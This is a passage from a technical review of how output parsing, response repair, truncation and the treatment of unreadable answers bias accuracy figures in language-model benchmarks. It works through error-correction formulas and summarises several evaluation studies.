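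Han and colleagues give no scores without repair, but their figures allow an estimate for Llama 3.3 70B. The cut-off sentences contained 52% of the terms. If the parser had treated those responses as empty, recall would have been 0.48 × 0.932, or about 0.45. With a precision of 0.93, F1 would have been about 0.60, compared with 0.83 with repair and 0.91 with the 4,096-token limit. Repair therefore recovered roughly 0.22 of the 0.31 in F1 that would have been lost under the short limit, and only a longer response could recover the rest.

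*TruncProof* (2026) instead constrains generation so that the model completes valid JSON within the output limit. This removes the need to close the list afterwards, but the list can still be missing items.

### Repairing, refusing and flagging

The main argument for repair is that it recovers real answers, as the clinical study shows. Repair also keeps the comparison between models on the same questions. *LatentMD* (2026) excluded every response that reached the length limit, which removed 12–13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses and none of GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding, found that many responses that reached the limit already included a complete solution.

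The argument for refusing to repair responses is the same as the argument for strict parsing. A score based on repaired responses hides failures that a user without a repair program would encounter. For evaluators who don't want to repair responses, json_repair has a strict mode that reports an error for problems such as duplicate field names or missing separators.

Even cautious repair can make right answers wrong. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) tested simple rewriting rules on short answers to questions about images. The rules produced a net gain of 432 right answers, or 0.26 percentage points, but turned 31 right answers into wrong ones. Standardising the accepted answers in the answer key instead recovered 1,767 right answers and made none wrong. Evaluators should therefore check whether the answer key is too narrow before changing what models wrote.

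A middle course is to repair responses but flag each repair, recording what the parser changed and whether the response reached the length limit. The evaluator can then report accuracy with and without the repaired responses. QSTN, however, tries the standard JSON reader, then json_repair, and returns the result in the same form either way, so its output does not show which answers were repaired.

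In *CleanScore* (2026), two Qwen models reached a 320-token limit on 40.7% and 29.8% of arithmetic questions, and they rarely used the expected answer phrase. *CleanScore* reran them with a 768-token limit and a parser that also accepted boxed answers, and reported the new result beside the original.

Reporting accuracy before and after repair is also useful when the model makes the repair. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) sent faulty output back to the model with an error message up to three times, and reported accuracy on the first attempt and after the repairs. It also retried when the data did not match the reference answer, so the second figure reflects extra chances to get the content right.

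If a parser has to fill in a missing answer, reporting how often this happened lets readers judge the effect. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had models play a game with two possible actions per turn. In one test, they substituted a random action in 30 of 1,000 decisions because the model's final answer was cut off. About half of these would be right by chance, which adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to the share of correct actions.

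Evaluations have to flag responses that reach the length limit separately from those that fail to parse. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), 65% of responses to the multiple-choice test MMLU were cut off, but the parser failed on no more than 12.4% of any model's responses. The parser must therefore have extracted answers from cut-off responses that made up more than half of the total. The study recommends a length limit high enough to keep cut-offs below 5%.

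Flags are most useful if the evaluator also keeps the original text. Marks and Vollberg stored each parsed response beside its extracted value, and a later audit found 25 wrong values among 2,400 ratings from Grok 4.3. Their parser took the last number in each response, but the model had sometimes answered first and then given an explanation that contained another number. Fourteen of the wrong values were within the permitted range, so a range check could not have caught them. Marks and Vollberg could correct all 25 from the stored text, but they had not kept the responses their parser rejected, so they could not check whether any of those contained a usable answer.

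## How reading errors add up to a wrong accuracy figure

False rejections lower a model's measured accuracy and false acceptances raise it. These errors partly cancel, and the net error depends on both the model's true accuracy and how good the parser is.

### From true to measured accuracy

Let p be the true accuracy, the share of responses whose intended answer is right. Let f be the share of those right answers that the evaluation scores as wrong, and g the share of wrong or missing answers that it scores as right. Right answers then add p(1 − f) to the score and wrong ones add (1 − p)g, so the measured accuracy is

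A = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Suppose f is 0.08 and g is 0.02, and a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The evaluation loses 72 of the 900 right answers and accepts 2 of the 100 wrong ones, so the model scores 83%. Subtracting p from A gives the bias:

A − p = (1 − p)g − pf

The bias is zero when p = g/(f + g), which is 20% for this parser. Below that point the measured accuracy is too high, and above it too low:

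| True accuracy | Lost to false rejection | Gained from false acceptance | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 points | 1.8 points | 11% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 47% |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 100% | 8.0 | 0 | 92% |

The same parser overstates the accuracy of weak models, which give many wrong answers that it can accept by mistake, and understates the accuracy of strong models, which give many right answers that it can miss. This shrinks the gap between the 10% and 90% models from 80 points to 72. Since even a perfect model scores 92%, an evaluator could mistake a plateau at that level for a limit of the models.

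The same formula applies when a language model judges the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. This judge overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

The true accuracy p at which the bias changes sign depends on the task. Suppose a parser misreads a share m of responses, whatever their intended answer, and the answer it extracts instead is right with probability c. Then f = m(1 − c) and g = mc, and the sign changes at p = c. On the next-action task in ACPBench Hard, a random possible action is right about 24% of the time. If the parser extracted such an action from 5% of responses, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 77.2%, and one with a true accuracy of 10% would score 10.7%. When the answer is a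 long list that has to be exactly right, c is close to zero, so misreadings almost always lower the score.

### Correcting the figure

An evaluator who knows f and g can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

p = (A − g) / (1 − f − g)

For the model that measured 83%, this gives 0.81/0.90, or 90%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A right answer corresponds to a person with the disease, and a response scored as right corresponds to a positive test.

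The corrected figure can be much less certain than the original. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The test missed about 6% of infections and gave false positives for about 3% of uninfected people. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 uninfected people.

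The correction is also unstable when 1 − f − g is close to zero, because dividing by such a small number turns small errors in A, f or g into large errors in p. At exactly zero, right and wrong answers have the same chance of being scored as right, so the score contains no information about accuracy. GPT OSS 120B's score of 0 on the applicability task could be such a case. If the parser or the stop strings spoiled every list the model wrote, then f was 1 and g was 0, and any true accuracy would have produced the same score.

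The formula can also return impossible values. With f = 0.08 and g = 0.02, a measured accuracy of 1% becomes −1.1%, and 95% becomes 103%. This can happen by chance in a small test, but it can also mean that the error rates came from responses unlike those in the evaluation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often reviewers made similar points, replaced negative estimates with zero. That gives a possible value but does not explain any mismatch in the error rates.

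### When the better model scores lower

If f and g are the same for every model, and together come to less than 1, the parser distorts the scores but keeps the models in the right order. The order can change when the rates differ. Suppose g is 0.02 for two models, but the better one more often writes its answers in a form that the parser misreads:

| | True accuracy | f | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
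| Model X | 70% | 0.02 | 69.2% |
| Model Y | 75% | 0.15 | 64.3% |

Y is 5 points better but scores about 5 points lower. It would lose its lead as soon as its false-rejection rate passed 8.4%.

Differences of this size are realistic. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a regular expression found no answer in 47.4% of one Llama 3 model's MMLU-Pro responses, compared with 1.3% for the largest Gemma 3 model. Such differences also explain why *vSkipper* got opposite results from two extraction rules. The strict rule could not read 20.5% of the original model's responses and 9.2% of the modified model's. The last-number rule misread 2.9% of the modified model's responses and none of the original's. With the two rules combined, the modified model came out 3.3 points worse.

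The same thing can happen to one model before and after training. In the BBH case described earlier, the model's first answer was right more often after the extra training, but its score fell because f had risen.

Applying the same correction to both models cannot fix a reversed ranking. The correction subtracts the same g from both scores and divides both by the same number below 1, which keeps the order and widens the gap. With a shared f of 0.085, halfway between the two models' true rates, the corrected accuracy would be 75.1% for X and 69.6% for Y.

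Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data. Two language models judged the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The figures show Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
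| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The separate corrections look better, but their 95% confidence intervals were at least 98 points wide. For Gemma's answers, 1 − f − g was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, so the correction magnified small errors. Fiedler also tried PPI++, which starts from each model's accuracy on hand-labelled responses and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are unreliable. It put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points.

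### Why more questions do not help

A larger test reduces the effect of chance, but each new question is subject to the same reading errors. For the 90% model that measures 83%, the usual 95% confidence interval is

A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n)

where n is the number of questions:

| Questions | 95% interval around 83% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75.6% to 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 80.7% to 85.3% |
| 10,000 | 82.3% to 83.7% |

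The interval from 100 questions includes the true accuracy of 90% only because it is so wide. The larger tests produce narrower intervals, but around an incorrect accuracy figure.

Correcting the score removes the bias but adds uncertainty about f and g, which an evaluator has to estimate from responses checked by hand. If that check covers m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

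[A(1 − A)/n + p²f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − p)²g(1 − g)/m₀] / (1 − f − g)²

Only the first term shrinks as the test grows. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the same error rates as before, and a check of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is 2.4 points with 1,000 test questions and 1.7 points with unlimited questions. Only checking more answers could reduce it further. For their less reliable judge, Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that, at a measured accuracy of 30%, it takes about 200 hand-labelled responses to bring the confidence interval below 10 points, even with an unlimited test.

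### Responses with no readable answer

The rate f also includes right answers lost because the parser returned nothing. Evaluators disagree about how to treat unparsed responses, and the choice can change the score more than misreadings do. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with ten options each. The parser reads 850 of the responses, and 680 of those are right.

| Treatment of the other 150 | Score | Question it answers |
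|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 68% | How often does the model give a right answer that this parser can read? |
| Fill in random options | 69.5% expected | What would the score be if a guess replaced every unreadable answer? |
| Exclude them | 80% | How accurate are the answers that the parser can read? |
| Count them as right | 83% | What would the score be if every unreadable answer were right? |

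*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts unparsed answers and refusals as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model, and no model can raise its score by declining the hard ones. Suppose a model would get 700 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses the 200 hardest, including 40 it would have got right. Excluding the refusals raises its score from 70% to 82.5%, while counting them as wrong lowers it to 66%.

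The drawback is that the score then reflects both how well a model does the task and how well it follows instructions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort 38,377 documents into 16 categories. The parser failed on 9 responses from gpt-oss-20b and 2,771 from Mistral 7B. Excluding those failures raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points.

Excluding unparsed responses gives the true accuracy only if right and wrong answers are equally likely to be unreadable. Let u₁ be the unparsed share of right answers and u₀ that of wrong ones. If the parser makes no other mistakes, the score after exclusion is

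p(1 − u₁) / [p(1 − u₁) + (1 − p)(1 − u₀)]

A model that runs out of space on hard questions will have a higher u₀. If its true accuracy is 70%, with u₁ = 0.05 and u₀ = 0.30, it scores 76%. A model that explains its right answers at length in an unexpected format may have a higher u₁ instead. Swapping the two rates gives a score of 63%, so excluding unreadable responses can make a model look better or worse than it is.

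Srivastava and colleagues justify exclusion by saying that the failures they inspected were the models' own faults, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition. That is a better argument for counting the responses as wrong, since excluding them removes the models' mistakes from the score. Exclusion does little harm when failures are rare, as in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which excluded only 71 of 102,048 responses.

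Some evaluations use both conventions at once. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) leaves failures out of precision, recall and F1 but keeps them in the total for accuracy. A model that gave no usable verdict on half the items and judged the rest perfectly would have an F1 score of 1 and an accuracy of 50%.

Random guesses make sense only for multiple-choice questions. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) fills in a random option when its search patterns find nothing, and Nowak and colleagues call this the standard fallback. This treats every model like an exam candidate who never leaves a blank, but the points added by guessing don't measure ability. With two options per question instead of ten, the expected score in the example would be 75.5%.

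*QuickScope* (2026) searches for questions that are hard for models. It counts timeouts and formatting failures as correct answers so that the search does not favor questions that merely cause these problems.

The choice of how to score unreadable responses changes accuracy most when few responses can be read. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an accuracy of 5%, but only 5% of its responses could be parsed, so nearly all the readable ones must have been right. Excluding the unreadable responses would have given a score near 100%, and replacing them with random true-or-false guesses would have given about 52%. Sieker and Zarrieß advise caution with this result, and none of the three figures is a sound estimate of how well the model reasons.

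Comparisons between conditions can also be skewed because the condition itself can make responses unreadable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) disturbed models' internal computation and tested whether they could detect the disturbance. More of the models' reports generally went unparsed as the disturbance grew, so dropping those reports left an unrepresentative set of pairs to compare. The study therefore also computed its results with unparsed reports included and counted as no evidence of detection.

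*AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages sway a model's yes-or-no judgements, could not parse 7.1% of the models' responses, and two models produced about two-thirds of the failures. It filled in the missing answers in two ways, one that made the difference between conditions as small as possible and one that made it as large as possible. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recalculated each model's error rate with unparsed ratings counted as positive, as negative, or dropped. The rate changed by less than 2 points for five of the seven models and by at most 6.1 points for the other two.

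### Strict and lenient scores as bounds

It is tempting to report a strict score and a lenient score and assume that the true accuracy lies between them. This would be safe if the strict parser never accepted a wrong answer and the lenient one never rejected a right one, but most parsers do some of both. Suppose the strict parser has f = 0.20 and g = 0.02, and the lenient one has f = 0.06 and g = 0.08:

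| True accuracy | Strict score | Lenient score | Is the truth between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | 12.3% | No, both are too high |
| 30% | 25.4% | 33.8% | Yes |
| 80% | 64.4% | 76.8% | No, both are too low |

The strict score is too low when true accuracy is above 9% and too high when it is below 9%. The lenient score is too high only when true accuracy is below 57%. True accuracy therefore lies between the two scores only when it is between 9% and 57%.

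A lenient score can be lower than a strict one. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and neither rule marks a wrong answer as correct. The strict rule finds no answer in 50 of the correct responses because they lack the expected marker, so it gives a score of 65%. A last-number rule reads those 50 correctly but misreads 200 of the other correct responses because another number follows the answer, so it gives 50%. Using the last-number rule only when the strict rule finds nothing gives the true 70%. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* warns that a last-number rule can overturn an answer that the strict rule read correctly. Using the looser rule only as a fallback prevents this, so the combined score is never lower than the strict one, though it can still be below the true accuracy.

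Close agreement between the two scores is also weak evidence, since both parsers may make the same mistake, such as accepting an answer that the model later retracts.

Limits on the error rates give safer bounds. If an evaluator can show that f is at most F and g at most G, the true accuracy lies between

(A − G)/(1 − G) and A/(1 − F)

apart from sampling error. The lower bound assumes that the parser lost no right answers and accepted as many wrong ones as the limit allows, and the upper bound assumes the reverse. Edwards and colleagues recommend a similar range of calculations when nobody has measured the error rates, leaving out any combination that could not have produced the observed score. With F = 0.15 and G = 0.05, model X's 69.2% is compatible with a true accuracy of 68% to 81%, and model Y's 64.3% with 62% to 76%. The ranges overlap, so these scores cannot settle which model is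 better.

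## What studies have measured

Researchers can measure a parser's effect by scoring the same responses in several ways and comparing each score with a reference, usually the judgment of people or of a larger language model. The studies below tested regular expressions, models trained to extract or judge answers, and a follow-up question to the model under evaluation. None tested a grammar that drops tokens, so their percentages do not apply directly to ACPBench Hard, but some of their findings about where errors arise still apply.

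*BERT-as-a-Judge* covers the most models and tasks. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read the responses to find the intended answers. Jo and colleagues studied models that reason at length before they answer.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Ways of reading | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BERT-as-a-Judge* | 36 open-weight models, 135 million to 70 billion parameters | 15 tests: multiple choice, finding answers in a passage, mathematics | A regular expression; several model judges | Labels from a larger model, partly checked by people |
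| Molfese and colleagues | Five, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Three multiple-choice tests | 18 regular expressions; option probabilities; two trained extractors | People's reading of 1,000 responses |
| Jo and colleagues | Five reasoning models, 8 to 32 billion parameters | Multiple choice, arithmetic, trivia | Five extraction rules; asking the model again | People's reading of 300 disputed responses |

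### Finding an answer and recognising it

*BERT-as-a-Judge* prompted each model to end its response with "Final answer:" and the answer. A regular expression extracted the text after that phrase, and a second program compared it with the answer key. Multiple-choice answers had to match the key exactly. For passages, the comparison used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. For mathematics, it used Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions.

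The reference came from Nemotron Super v1.5, a language model that was given the question, the full response and the right answer, and classified the response as correct or incorrect. The study split the gap between the two accuracy figures into a part due to responses in which the regular expression found nothing and a part that arose in the later comparison. These are some of the results, in percentage points. The last column gives the average change in the model's rank among the 36.

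| Model | Tasks | Total gap | No answer found | Comparison | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Llama 3 1B | Passages | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 | Down 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Passages | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | Down 2.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | Up 3.5 |
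| Gemma 3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |

Qwen3 32B lost almost 24 points on multiple choice even though the regular expression found a match in nearly every response, so an evaluator who monitored only unparsed responses would have missed the problem. Gemma 3 4B's score barely changed, but it rose six places in the ranking because other models lost points.

Falcon 3 7B was asked to find a squared length in a triangle and gave the right answer, 45, but its last line was `Final answer: \( \boxed{45} \)`, and the LaTeX commands around the number prevented the match. For passages, the usual cause was wordiness. If the right answer is "Weinreich" and a model gives "the definition proposed by Weinreich", ROUGE-L in its common form uses the same formula as the F1 score for shared words described earlier, which gives 2 × 1 / (5 + 1), or 0.33. This answer counts as wrong under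 a cut-off of 0.5, the study's default for scores between 0 and 1.

A token-dropping grammar would have handled the Falcon answer better if given only the last line, but worse if given the whole response. The `index` rule from ACPBench Hard would discard the LaTeX in the last line and return 45. Given the whole response, it would return 2, because the model began by restating the problem and the first digit it wrote was the exponent in `AD^2`.

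*BERT-as-a-Judge* also tested a fallback. Its authors trained a small model of 210 million parameters to judge responses, and in one experiment they used it only when the regular expression found nothing. The table shows how often each method agreed with the reference on whether a response was right, in per cent:

| Tasks | Regular expression | With the judge as fallback | Judge for every response |
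|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Passages | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

The fallback recovered only a small part of the difference on multiple choice and passages because it was never applied to responses that the regular expression parsed but that then failed the comparison. A fallback would run even less often after a token-dropping parser, which seldom reports a failure.

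An unreadable response lowers measured accuracy only if its answer was correct. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the regular expression found no answer in any response from Llama 3 1B or Llama 3 70B. Measured accuracy fell by the share of answers that were correct, which was 3.3 points for the 1B model and 33.3 points for the 70B model. On MATH, a larger set of competition problems, 92.1% of Llama 3 70B's responses were unreadable, and its measured accuracy fell by 73.1 points.

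### Where regular expressions scored too high

The regular expression gave a higher accuracy than the reference in only 25 of the 540 combinations of 36 models and 15 tests, all on multiple choice. It exceeded the reference by more than one point in five of these, all on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

These net figures can conceal errors that cancel. Let r be the share of all responses that the regular expression wrongly rejected, and a the share that it wrongly accepted. The net error is a − r, and the share of responses on which it disagreed with the reference is a + r. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports both quantities for each model and test, so they can be solved for a and r:

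a = (disagreement + net error) / 2

r = (disagreement − net error) / 2

| Model and test | Net error | Disagreement | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, GPQA | +5.8 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 1B, GPQA | +2.0 | 9.6% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | +0.3 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, GPQA | −38.6 | 39.1% | 38.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | −73.1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.0% |

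Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Llama 3 1B's score on GPQA was only two points too high, yet almost one verdict in ten was wrong. Gemma 3 27B's net error on MMLU was small because there were few errors of either kind.

The bias formula helps explain why GPQA stands out, since it has only four options and the models averaged about 32% accuracy on it. The AIME is at least as hard, but a misread number is rarely the right one, and the regular expression never gave too high a score on it. Some of the apparent false acceptances on GPQA may also be mistakes in the reference, since people disagreed with it on 2.7% of the GPQA responses they checked.

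### Whether reasoning seems to help

Molfese and colleagues varied both the prompt and the method of reading the response. They used four prompts: one with no format instruction, one requesting reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter, one requesting only the answer line, and one with five worked examples. They collected 1,000 responses by giving all five models 50 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, under each prompt. Four annotators who did not see the answer key identified the letter each response indicated or marked the response as having no valid answer.

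They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the observed share of matching labels and e the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

If the four letters are equally common, e is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.843 means that about 88% of labels match. The table gives kappa × 100 between each method and people, with the agreement among the annotators in the last row:

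| Method | No format given | Reasoning first | Answer only | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| People | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

xFinder is a family of models that Yu and colleagues released in 2024. They trained it on questions, options and responses to return the option a response had chosen, as an alternative to writing ever more regular expressions. All the methods did well when models gave just the answer, and all did worse when models reasoned first. The low figure for option probabilities under the free prompt means that the letter a model considered most probable after "Answer:" often differed from the one it gave when it could write freely.

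These differences were large enough to change a conclusion about the models. The next table gives accuracy on the full MMLU-Redux, in per cent:

| Model | Regular expressions: answer only | Regular expressions: reasoning first | xFinder: answer only | xFinder: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1 | 37.7 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
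| Phi 3.5 mini | 67.8 | 70.1 | 68.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 75.8 |

When answers were extracted with regular expressions, reasoning before answering lowered the two weakest models' scores by 5.4 points each, but with xFinder, reasoning first raised them slightly. Both methods showed a gain for the three stronger models, because those models more often finished with a readable answer.

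The choice of method also changed a ranking. When the models answered OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, without a format instruction, the regular expressions put Llama 3.1 8B first (81.4%), Phi 3.5 mini second (80.0%) and Qwen2.5 7B third (77.0%). xFinder reversed the order, with Qwen2.5 at 85.2%, Phi at 83.0% and Llama still at 81.4%. The regular expressions happened to suit only Llama's responses.

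Asking for only the answer makes it easy to read but can prevent the model from working it out. Molfese and colleagues found the largest drop in science and mathematics, where accuracy measured with xFinder was five points lower with the answer-only prompt than with no format instruction. The drop can be much larger for arithmetic. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the models' average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1% when they had to reply with only the answer line and 73.6% when they could reason before writing it. Dropping the format instruction made no further difference, so asking for a marked final line after free reasoning seems to have little effect on accuracy on such problems.

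However, even that mild instruction lowered average accuracy on CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, from 86.7% without any format instruction to 76.5% with the marked line. The CoQA instruction also required an exact quotation from the passage, which may explain part of the drop.

### Extractors that supply an answer

xFinder agreed with people more often than regular expressions did, but its mistakes tended to run in one direction. The annotators found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 responses, and 29 of these were among the 250 in which the model reasoned first. Some had reached the 512-token limit, and others supported one option and then named a different one. When xFinder and the annotators disagreed, it was mostly because xFinder had returned a letter for such a response.

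This could account for part of xFinder's higher accuracy. If an extractor returned a letter for each of those 29 responses and was right a quarter of the time, it would add 2.9 points to the accuracy with reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, xFinder's advantage over the regular expressions under that prompt ranged from 0.6 points for Qwen2.5 to 6.1 for Llama 3.2.

To test how xFinder handles contradictory responses, Molfese and colleagues had another language model alter them so that the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another. The larger xFinder model marked 1.3% of these as having no valid answer. It also marked 3.3% of the responses made by joining explanations for two different options.

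In a further test, each response contained a list of the options and a statement that the right one was easy to identify, but ended before giving an answer. The larger xFinder still returned a letter for 58.9% of these responses on MMLU-Redux, and 68.2% of those letters were right. A model that gave only such responses would have scored 40% on MMLU-Redux and 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The extractor was evidently solving the questions itself. The smaller xFinder also returned many letters, but their accuracy was at best slightly above chance, so it seems to have been guessing.

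A grammar cannot make this mistake, because it contains no knowledge of the subject. It can still accept an answer that the model mentioned without choosing, but not one that is missing from the response. A grammar is also easier to check, because anyone can trace why it returned a particular answer.

Jo and colleagues propose a different method, Answer Regeneration. After a model responds, they give it the original question and its response, followed by "Answer:", with its reasoning mode switched off. For multiple-choice questions they compare the probabilities of the answer letters, and for other questions they read the short text the model adds. Huang and colleagues used a similar second turn for ACPBench Hard.

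Their results for GSM8K show how much depends on the rule. The first three rows read the same responses (accuracy in per cent):

| Reading | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B | R1-Llama 8B | R1-Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness's strict rule | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| The harness's flexible rule | 33.3 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| A wider set of answer phrases | 89.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Asking the model again | 95.0 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

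R1-Llama 8B scored twice as high as Qwen3 32B under the flexible rule but came last of the four models under the wider set of phrases. Asking again gave the highest score for three of the models, but the wider set of phrases gave a slightly higher score for Qwen3 8B.

On MMLU, the strict rule ranked Qwen3 8B above the 32B and 14B versions, and the wider phrases put the 14B version first. Asking a second question ranked them by size, with accuracies of 87.1% for 32B, 85.0% for 14B and 83.3% for 8B. Jo and colleagues take this order as a sign that the method is more accurate, but this is weak evidence because it assumes the models' true order. Their manual check is better evidence. They labelled the intended answer in 300 responses on which the rule and the second question disagreed, and the second question matched their labels far more often.

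The same check on GSM8K was less encouraging. Where the two methods disagreed, asking again was right in 16.3% of cases and the extraction rule was right in 6.1%. Neither was right in at least three-quarters of these cases.

A second question meant to extract the answer from a response can also change that answer. Jo and colleagues tested this by giving the responses to other models. When Gemma 3 1B extracted the answers from Qwen3 32B's responses on MMLU, accuracy was 86.9%, almost the same as when Qwen3 32B extracted its own. Gemma 3 1B is too small to have solved most of the questions, so it must mainly have been reporting Qwen3 32B's answers. But R1-Llama 8B scored 68.8% when it extracted its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3 8B extracted them. Qwen3 8B may have extracted the answers more accurately, or it may have completed some of the 6.7% of responses in which R1-Llama had not finished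 reasoning. Jo and colleagues recommend using the evaluated model itself for the second question, so that another model's reasoning does not raise the score.

Models that judge correctness can be less reliable still. Jo and colleagues had several models grade Qwen3 32B's answers to trivia questions, using the same grading prompt. The measured accuracy was 49.5% with Qwen3 14B as the judge, 49.4% with Qwen3 8B, 3.1% with Qwen3 32B and 93.9% with R1-Llama 8B. Comparisons with people's verdicts on 100 answers confirmed that R1-Llama 8B tended to accept wrong answers and that Qwen3 32B, the largest of these four judges, tended to reject right ones.

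### Responses left out of the comparison

A study can also use a careful parser and still leave a wide range of possible results. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and allowed models to reply "ABSTAIN". They used a parser they call robust for the main results, and also examined how much the choice of parser mattered for six of their nine models. For Qwen3 8B, which was not among the six, the missing responses matter more.

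Qwen3 8B abstained in 89.0% of its counted responses, the second-highest rate of the nine models. Only 76.9% of its responses counted, and the rest were excluded because they were incomplete or had no valid answer. Its abstention rate over all responses would be 68.4% if none of the excluded responses were abstentions and 91.5% if all of them were. At 68.4%, Qwen3 8B would fall from second place to eighth if the other models' rates stayed the same.

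Kim and Jung counted a completed response without a readable letter as wrong when the right option was present, but excluded it when that option was removed. They mainly compared accuracy in the first condition with the abstention rate in the second. For Qwen3 8B the difference was 2.4 points, the smallest of any model, but it would be 23 points if the excluded responses counted as failures to abstain. They advise reading that model's rates together with its share of usable responses.

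The abstention study also reported two Gemini 2.5 models separately because their responses were often incomplete or hard to parse. That is reasonable given its subject, but its main results therefore describe only models whose response format suited the evaluation.

### How far the references can be trusted

*BERT-as-a-Judge* used a model to produce its reference labels, so its findings depend on the accuracy of those labels. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations to check them, and 97.5% matched the model's labels. About a third of the 80 disagreements concerned ambiguous responses. People had misread the response in 19% of the disagreements, about as often as the model had (17%).

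An error rate of 2.5% cannot explain a gap of 20 or 30 points. But 20 of the 25 overstatements by the regular expression were below one point, smaller than this error rate, so they could come from the reference as easily as from the parser. Nemotron may also have judged some models' responses less well than the average suggests, which would not show because the study reports agreement by test and not by model.

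The small judge had an advantage over the regular expression, because its training labels came from the same model that supplied the reference. It might have learned Nemotron's mistakes and received credit for repeating them. Its 97.7% agreement on multiple choice can be converted into expected agreement with people. If ρ is the agreement between people and the reference, and A the judge's agreement with the reference, then

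agreement with people = (2ρ − 1)A + 1 − ρ

provided that the judge's mistakes are independent of the reference's. With ρ = 0.975 this gives 95.3%. Even if the judge had copied every mistake in the reference, the figure would be 95.2%. The regular expression's 88.8% becomes 86.9%, so the advantage of the judge survives.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open European language model, stopped using rule-based extraction because some models did not format their answers correctly. It instead averaged the verdicts of three large models, and it reports that such judges correlate substantially better with human judgments. Its support for *BERT-as-a-Judge* is not fully independent, since the two papers share two authors and both use a Nemotron model as a judge.

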